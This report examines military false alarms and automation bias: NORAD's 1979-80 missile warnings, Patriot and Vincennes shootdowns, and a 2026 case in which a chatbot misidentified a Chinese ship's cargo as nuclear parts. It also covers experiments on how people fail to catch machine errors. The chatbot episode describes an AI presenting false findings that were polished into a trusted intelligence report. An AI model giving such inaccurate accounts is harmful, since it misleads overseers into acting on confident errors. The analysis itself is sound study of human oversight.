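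Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 fits the call better than November 1979. The June alarm began at 2:25 in the morning, and a count of 2,200 would be expected from a machine that was putting twos in place of zeros. In November the screens showed about 1,400 missiles. Odom was also on the June conference call, which he described to Brzezinski as "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's 2012 account nevertheless dates the call to November, and Gates says the cause was a set of exercise tapes, which would also place it then. Gates or Brzezinski probably mistook the cause of the November alarm for the cause of the June one.

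The exact sequence is harder to believe or disprove. On 3 June, only five minutes passed between the start of the threat assessment conference and NORAD's formal "no". Three quick calls might fit into that time, though NORAD had already told the other posts that the warning was false. Even in the memoir's account, the president, who would have been called next, was not called.

### How often alarms were raised

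Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980. Routine conferences followed a non-threatening detection or a change in a sensor's position or set-up.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
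| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

In the first half of 1980, duty officers held about twelve missile display conferences a day, and about one in 32 concerned a possible threat to North America. Over the whole period, there was about one threat assessment conference for every thousand conferences at the lowest level. These figures leave out most computer errors, which NORAD thought happened two or three times a year but did not record before June 1980.

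Computer faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, and sensors caused the other two. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the coast of Oregon detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and identified it as a submarine-launched missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had called him at four in the morning with a predicted impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Strictly, the duty officer should have started a different call that included Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

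The remaining conference followed a real launch in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

In a much earlier false alarm, on 5 October 1960, a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated dozens of Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officers soon realised the alarm was false. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, far longer than one from a missile. The equipment probably matched these late echoes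 to more recent pulses, which made the moon seem close.

### Safeguards that caused alarms

Brown found the November 1979 false alarm reassuring because the warning reached the commanders by several paths, and people used the disagreement between them to find the mistake. Hart and Goldwater similarly wrote of June 1980 that the country was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because the "human part" of the system had corrected the electronic part.

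Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was more critical in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He argued that redundancy, which means adding backups and checks in case one part fails, can itself cause accidents. Each addition makes a system more complicated and harder to understand, and gives faults new ways to spread. It can also make the people in charge overconfident. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, officials blamed these alarms on a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the real causes were faults in the design of the command system.

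The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support his account of the causes. NORAD was testing its computers when the false attack of November 1979 appeared on the live screens. The messages that went wrong in June 1980 were sent only to check the lines, and a blank message in a different format could not have displayed 200 missiles. On 3 June, an aircraft took off because of a conference that was intended to reassure everyone.

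The reply to Sagan is that redundancy also ended every one of these alarms. Crews checked the raw sensor data, which contradicted the displays. The check worked because that data did not pass through the faulty equipment. Nobody came close to ordering a nuclear launch in either year, and the measures SAC took were easy to reverse.

But this reply depends on the sensors detecting nothing. Sagan pointed out that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a political crisis, could have made officers much more nervous. The Senate's figures allow a rough estimate of the first risk. Sensors made 69 possibly threatening detections in the first half of 1980. If each took ten minutes to resolve and they came at random, a 33-minute alarm like that of 3 June had about a 1 in 90 chance of overlapping with one. An overlap would have removed the simplest reason for dismissing the alarm, but it would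 not have meant war, since a few real missiles would still not have matched the hundreds on the screen.

Podvig objects that the operators gave a great deal of weight to a screen of random numbers, because their checklists told them to respond to it, even though they had sensor data showing that there was no attack. He suggests that an option such as "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. He also asks what would happen if the screen displayed an assessment by artificial intelligence that NORAD could not explain. A telephone call to NORAD might then not settle the matter. The crews of 1980 had an easier task, since they only had to notice that the screen showed missiles when the sensors had detected none.

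Greater distrust of warnings is also risky. Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to lead officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers could have handled a real attack after stray data had confused them. Podvig notes that an officer trained to expect an attacker to use such confusion as a trick might find it harder to dismiss an obvious error, much as the Russian radar crew in 1995 could fit a lone rocket into a plan for a surprise attack.

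American precautions could also have alarmed the Soviet Union. In June 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. There is no evidence that Soviet forces reacted to any of these alarms.

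### What was repaired

After the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without first warning the other users. It also built a separate site for testing. It had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but had not received the money. Once the alarm had made the need obvious, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months.

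After June 1980, NORAD moved to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and kept voice lines open between the command posts so that officers could compare their screens at once. Engineers then removed the field for the number of missiles from the line-check message and added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it. NORAD also added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded if a message reporting missiles went out. GAO, the congressional auditor, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that these changes should prevent a repeat of the June alarms.

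SAC also changed its procedure. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors. This was probably the most valuable fix, because it would also work against unforeseen faults.

The engineers never fully proved that they had found the cause. In July 1980, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, and warned that some unrelated fault might one day produce another false alarm. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers, and that its central command post did not yet have a power supply that would keep working through a blackout. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980,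 though none had led to alert measures.

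## Air defences that fired on the wrong aircraft

Air-defence crews have fired on mistaken warnings several times and killed people, whereas nobody fired a weapon in response to the nuclear false alarms. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Such crews have only a few minutes to decide, and sometimes less than one. They usually believe they are the target, and they don't need a president's approval to defend themselves.

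### How Patriot classifies and fires

Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies radar tracks partly by how each object is flying and partly by whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The battery transmits a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too.

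*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot system's two operating modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the operator, who must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew can still abort a missile in flight. By the Pentagon's definition, Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon with its crew on the loop.

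Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once authorised, its computer handled almost everything, which Hawley considers reasonable for that task. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and objects are easier to confuse, but its automatic mode still gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley also found the software "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

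When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for an operator to direct step by step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was confident in the automatic mode afterwards. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the dangers of the mode, and twelve years later an officer who had investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything.

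### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for it. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew had reason to think its battery was the target. The crew challenged the object, received no reply and fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot had begun his descent, and killed both men on board.

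The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types available around the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have. They were so broad that a jet descending towards its own airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter.

IFF should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The ground crew had tested the aircraft's encrypted transponder before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

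The battery had no codes for a simpler, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft were using. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the entire transponder, the codes might not have helped.

A call to headquarters might have prevented the accident. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, in which the Tornado would probably have looked like a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes of the accident, but it is referring to the battery's isolation, not the automatic mode.

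The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

It is unclear how much of the decision the crew made itself. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot. Hawley blames both 2003 shootdowns on how the Army used the automatic mode. Whether a person approved the shot may have made little practical difference, since a crew that has learned to trust the computer and has only a minute to contradict it will usually approve what it recommends. Hawley argues that with a poorly trained crew, an automated system is "de facto" fully automated, even if the rules require human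 control.

US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed its rules without negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules inadequate.

### An order to get ready

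After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. They ordered batteries to keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track in April. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that they should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know about this setting or forgot it under pressure.

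The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker for the final approach. With no ballistic missile present, the seeker found an American F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what the interceptor had hit.

The standby procedure was a sensible precaution, but it changed the effect of a routine order. This fits Scott Sagan's argument that safeguards can cause accidents. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the board believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley attributes that judgement to hindsight bias and argues that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

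The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. This would have prevented similar mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get approval, so Patriot was effectively out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Four thousand friends for every enemy

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence during the invasion a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile.

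The problem of rare attacks also applies here. If each of those flights had passed once within view of each of the roughly 60 Patriot units, the units would have had about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and two fatal errors would be a rate of less than one in a million. But of the eleven engagements, nine were of real missiles and two were of friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake.

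The Board found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis warships also shared much less data than planners tended to assume, which left a battery "very much alone". The Board thought largely automatic operation and trust in the software suited heavy missile attacks, but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

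Hawley objects to using the same mode, with the same trust, in every situation, but he does not reject the automatic mode itself. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, people trying to approve every shot may be too slow, and more human control could then lead to more deaths. In an email to the Army laboratory, a commanding general described the operators' difficulty as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic. People are bad at staying alert for that one minute, and experiments on automation bias suggest they are also bad at checking a machine that is usually right.

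The Army has since added more oversight of decisions to fire and now teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. According to Hawley, the Army did not lengthen the training much, and crews still move to other jobs before they become really proficient. He still saw mistakes like those of 2003 when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script.

In a third friendly-fire incident, the aircraft attacked the air defences. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. The tracking error thus led to an attack before the Patriot had fired. Both sides belonged to the same military, so the incident went no further.

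### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

USS Vincennes carried Aegis, one of the most advanced air-defence systems of its day, which combined a long-range radar with computers that could track many objects at once and display them to the crew. On 3 July 1988 the system tracked Iran Air flight 655 correctly from shortly after take-off until two of the ship's missiles hit it. But the crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

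The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The Vincennes was fighting small Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Both airliners and military aircraft used the airport. Iran's military had warned the airport's control tower during earlier fighting, but did not this time.

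The crew had been expecting an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of unusual action over the American 4 July holiday weekend. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS Stark, by mistake, and sailors died because the ship reacted too late. The Navy then revised its rules to make clear that captains could fire without waiting to be shot at. The new rules made it more likely that a ship would fire on an aircraft that posed no threat.

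Within about three minutes of detecting the airliner, the crew was calling it an F-14. An operator had picked up, briefly and only once, a transponder code that Iranian F-14s used. He had set his equipment to listen at the distance of Bandar Abbas, and this setting did not automatically follow a moving target. The signal may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, with atmospheric conditions carrying it unusually far.

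| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A civilian code | A code used by Iranian F-14s |
| Height | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Descending rapidly |
| Course | Inside the commercial air corridor, a few miles from its centre | Out of its route, into an attack profile |

Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. They agreed, provided that he warned the aircraft first. The ship called on military and international distress frequencies but got no answer. According to the fact-checking website Snopes, the ship did not try the air traffic control frequencies, on which a civilian crew would have been most likely to respond. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because it was emitting no electronic signals that would have confirmed an attack.

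When the aircraft was somewhere between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer announced that it was losing height, and he repeated this over the ship's internal circuit, eventually shouting. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was then about nine miles away, and seven minutes and five seconds had passed since it was detected. Rogers had known about a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had spent most of them dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

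### Why nobody looked at the altitude

The petty officer's own screen would have shown the aircraft climbing. The investigators could not fully explain his mistake, and brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help. Their most plausible explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress expects a particular course of events and rejects information that does not fit. Three others in the control room also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached this view independently. If they had all relied on the same shouted report, their agreement was no more of a check than agreement between two sensors connected to the same faulty computer.

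Rogers relied on a senior officer beside him for advice about the air threat. That officer could have checked the altitude on his console but did not. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew and trusted. Rogers also preferred reports from his operators, whom he considered better trained to read the screens.

Officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Rogers had already held his fire once because the evidence was incomplete, so he might have hesitated again if he had been told correctly that the aircraft was climbing.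 But he had less than a minute to make the final decision, and might have fired anyway.

The crew's starting assumption may have mattered as much as anything on their screens. Local instructions required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", including those of scheduled airliners. Iran had rarely used aircraft against shipping since August 1986, and had last made a confirmed air attack on a ship five months earlier. An officer going by these facts alone would have guessed that the aircraft was an airliner. The gunfight, the delayed departure and the unanswered warnings made an attack seem more likely, but they did not make the Airbus look like an F-14 on radar. Crist ordered the labelling instruction corrected.

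Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but its design made this hard to notice. The large screens that the captain used could not show altitude in real time, so he and his officers had to look back and forth between displays. Crowe recommended showing on the main screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also pointed out that Aegis was never intended to identify aircraft types. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how militaries acquire and develop software contribute to accidents, and that explanations centred on the crew can overlook this.

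The Patriot crews should have been more suspicious of their computers, while the crew of the Vincennes should have checked theirs more often. Telling officers to trust machines less would therefore not have prevented all three shootdowns. Officers need to know which of a system's outputs are measurements and which are inferences. A radar measures altitude, but Patriot only infers that an object is an anti-radiation missile.

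### Mistakes in later conflicts with Iran

Iran's own air defences shot down an airliner in similar circumstances on 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected a counterattack. The operator of a short-range missile battery near Tehran mistook Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 for an incoming threat shortly after it took off from the city's main airport, and fired two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died. Iranian investigators said that the crew had misaligned the battery's radar after moving it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction, and that the operator had fired without approval from his command centre. The government had left the airspace open to civilian flights. It denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot down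 the airliner.

On 2 March 2026, during the American war against Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members survived, according to an Associated Press report carried by CBN, *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, reported that the three missiles came from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter rather than from the ground. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report on the same account, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If a pilot fired the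 missiles, the incident is weak evidence about automated air defence.

### Why no wider war followed

Most of these shootdowns gave the government that lost the aircraft little reason to strike back. Britain was fighting alongside the United States when it lost the Tornado, and had no reason to suspect that the Americans had shot it down deliberately. The two countries investigated in parallel, and the British board had access to American witness statements. Kuwait admitted its mistake at once, and Central Command thanked Kuwaiti forces for their help. But Iranian state television claimed that Iran had targeted one of the jets. If the jet had belonged to a country outside the war, a false claim like that could have led that country to blame the wrong state.

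Flight 752 carried mostly Iranians, along with citizens of Canada, Ukraine and other countries that were not fighting Iran. The foreign governments demanded answers and compensation. The United States, the only country Iran was close to war with, had not lost an aircraft.

Flight 655 is different because one side in a violent confrontation killed the other side's civilians. In April 1988 the United States had sunk or badly damaged three Iranian warships in the same waters. Iran already regarded the American naval presence as hostile, and Washington's first official explanation was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside its usual corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted him on all three points.

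Crowe may have just repeated what the ship had told him, since its report also described a descent. But all his errors made the shot look more justified, so an Iranian official could easily have taken them for a cover story. A government that had heard how advanced the ship's radar was might also have found it hard to believe that the crew mistook an Airbus for a fighter.

American officials then gave Iran more reasons for suspicion. Before the investigation had finished, the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* reported that Vice President George Bush insisted the United States was not at fault. In endorsing the final report, Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility because Iranian boats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*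 reports that he publicly acknowledged the crew's mistakes but defended the captain's decision. President Reagan did send Iran a note expressing deep regret, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*.

Snopes notes that Iran's government has never accepted that the shootdown was an accident. A little over two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a United Nations resolution for a ceasefire with Iraq, which it had resisted for a year. It did so even though a state normally has more reason to retaliate when it believes an attack was deliberate. In the letter of acceptance, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Cites War’s ‘Unprecedented Dimensions’* (1988), President Ali Khamenei wrote that the war was now drawing in other countries and "even engulfing innocent civilians", and gave the 290 deaths as his example.

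Al-Marashi (2025) argues in *Four Decades of War between Iran and America* that American intervention in the Gulf and the loss of the airliner forced Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, to accept the ceasefire. If Iranian leaders thought the United States had killed the passengers on purpose, they might well have concluded that it was entering the war on Iraq's side and that they could not win. They would have learned much less about American plans from a confirmed accident.

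"Forced" is probably too strong, however, because Iraq had been winning on the battlefield and Iran's navy had already suffered heavily in April. Khamenei's letter also served a public purpose, since the dead passengers gave the government a more honourable reason to stop fighting than military failure. The letter therefore does not prove what Iran's leaders privately believed about the shootdown.

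Iran's weakness probably did more to prevent a wider war than any American explanation. A stronger Iran with the same belief about American intentions might have attacked American ships, even though the crew of the Vincennes had made an honest mistake. A year earlier, an Iraqi pilot had killed American sailors aboard the Stark, but the United States accepted that the attack was a mistake and did not retaliate against Iraq, whose war against Iran suited American interests.

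The United States eventually paid $61.8 million to the passengers' families without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. The payment did not settle whether the shootdown was intentional. President Hassan Rouhani marked its 31st anniversary in a speech in which he also warned that Iran would reduce its commitments under the nuclear deal (Al-Monitor, 2019).

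## The AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026, and how well people check machines

In the spring of 2026, during the American war against Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot served as a decision-support system, and people made every decision, from sending out the report to launching aircraft. No autonomous weapon was involved. The episode became public on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

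The officials who planned the boarding apparently learned only when they looked into the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 knew that a computer had classified the aircraft they fired on.

### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees America's elite forces, and was studying intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The answer combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

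The report spread across the military, and commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They found that the chatbot had contributed to the report and had been wrong about the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

Accounts of CNN's story differ on how the secret material reached the chatbot. The Indian Express writes that the analyst supplied it along with the open sources, while Hindustan Times says the chatbot combined the two itself. If the analyst chose the inputs, a poor selection may have contributed to the error. If the software searched government databases, it may have used a record the analyst never saw. Such access would also suggest that the chatbot was a government system, but CNN could not establish whether it was government or commercial.

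The distinction may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and other companies on its classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst used any of these companies' products, and the episode may have happened before the announcement.

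### One news report and four unnamed sources

Almost everything known about the episode comes from CNN's four unnamed sources. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, two of them described armed personnel preparing to board the ship. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that others confirmed the account of the aircraft. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the ship's name and the exact date are not public.

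The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN's questions. In a later statement to The Daily Beast, which published *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the story. The official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", and that it is committed to rigorous verification.

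Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by the relevant inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments. The Azerbaijani news agency Report covered their letter on 20 September in *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he may have ways of checking the story. But the passages quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* cite only a "public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The letter therefore does not independently confirm CNN's account. No inspector general appears to have announced an investigation.

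The senators also asked about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Public reports said an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others who blame people. Both accounts could be true, because people have to keep a targeting database up to date. Report, citing CNN, says American commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If so, the two errors need different remedies, because newer data might have saved the school, while the chatbot apparently drew a false conclusion about the ship's cargo from the material it had.

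### Whether it almost started a war

The phrase "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes it to the same person who called the report "entirely false", while The Indian Express attributes the two remarks to different people. Perfil notes that there is too little public evidence to tell whether the operation would have led to a clash between the United States and China.

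Several more things would have had to go wrong. The boarding would have had to turn violent, or China would have had to retaliate for it, and the two governments would then have had to keep fighting after the search found no nuclear components. American officials could have admitted the mistake then, but Beijing might not have believed them, just as Iran never accepted that the crew of the USS Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 by accident.

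An incident in 1993 suggests that a false accusation against a Chinese ship need not lead to fighting. American intelligence analysts, working without chatbots, believed that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but neither country used force.

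However, China had consented to the inspection of the *Yinhe*. In 2026 armed Americans would have boarded the ship in the middle of a war, and a frightened sailor or boarder could have started shooting. A deadly clash was a realistic danger. A war between the United States and China was much less likely, although the source who spoke of one may have known details that CNN did not publish.

### How a standard format hid the source

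The analyst's second use of AI, which put the chatbot's answer into the standard format of an intelligence report, may have mattered as much as the first. According to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable. If the analyst had forwarded the answer unchanged, readers would have known it came from a chatbot and might have asked for the evidence.

*After the Intelligence Cycle*, by a group of practitioners in The Cipher Brief, argues that a finished report usually leaves out the alternatives the analyst considered and the weaknesses of the sources. This was a problem before chatbots, but an analyst who writes a report by hand has to put each claim into words, and may notice that nothing supports one of them. Software that rewrites findings in the approved style removes that opportunity.

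Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University, found the story believable. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), she recalls that bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from. She says AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the data's origin.

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information about the report's verification procedures, or about whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had introduced an error. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, the CIA's deputy director,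 Michael Ellis, said that analysts were experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite findings made with AI.

Such cargo is rare, as missile attacks are, which was another reason for caution. For illustration, if 1 ship in 100,000 carried parts for nuclear weapons and a chatbot wrongly flagged 1 harmless manifest in 1,000, only about 1 flagged ship in 100 would be carrying such parts. The command may already have had reasons to suspect this ship, which would make a flag more likely to be correct. But if the chatbot was given those reasons, anyone who treated its answer as separate evidence would have counted them twice.

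### The check that worked

The error went unnoticed during classification and most of the decision to act. People caught it after the military had begun to carry out the plan, but before anyone used force. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with finding it. Other accounts mention only officials, and Keating writes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how they found it. Perfil says they reviewed the original data and found inconsistencies.

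If that is right, the check resembled the ones that ended the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers compared a computer's display with the raw sensor data. A reviewer who had read only the finished report could not have told from its formatting whether the cargo was real. The manifest behind the report was also easier to examine than a radar track, which disappears after a few minutes.

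Having more time probably helped as well, since a ship is slow and preparing a boarding party takes far longer than the minute available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The prospect of seizing a Chinese vessel may also have led senior officers to ask for another look, although no source gives the reason.

Faster intelligence work could remove this protection. Some officials told CNN that the new tools were putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made speed an explicit aim. The Cipher Brief describes analysts who receive a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to review them. Analysts experience this as a delay, but somebody might use that time to notice that the ship is carrying something else.

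This case can't show how reliable such reviews are. One of CNN's sources said that AI hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but the news seldom covers mistakes that are corrected within hours and can't cover those that nobody notices. Experiments give a better idea of how often people catch a machine's errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong.

### What people do when the machine is wrong

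Psychologists studying automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. The Chinese ship episode looks like an error of commission, if the manifest or the other intelligence contradicted the chatbot.

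In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), eighty students flew missions in a simplified flight simulator while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer that monitored the gauges and advised them what to do, usually correctly. When the computer failed to report a problem, these students responded to the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, the students who had one followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges were always accurate.

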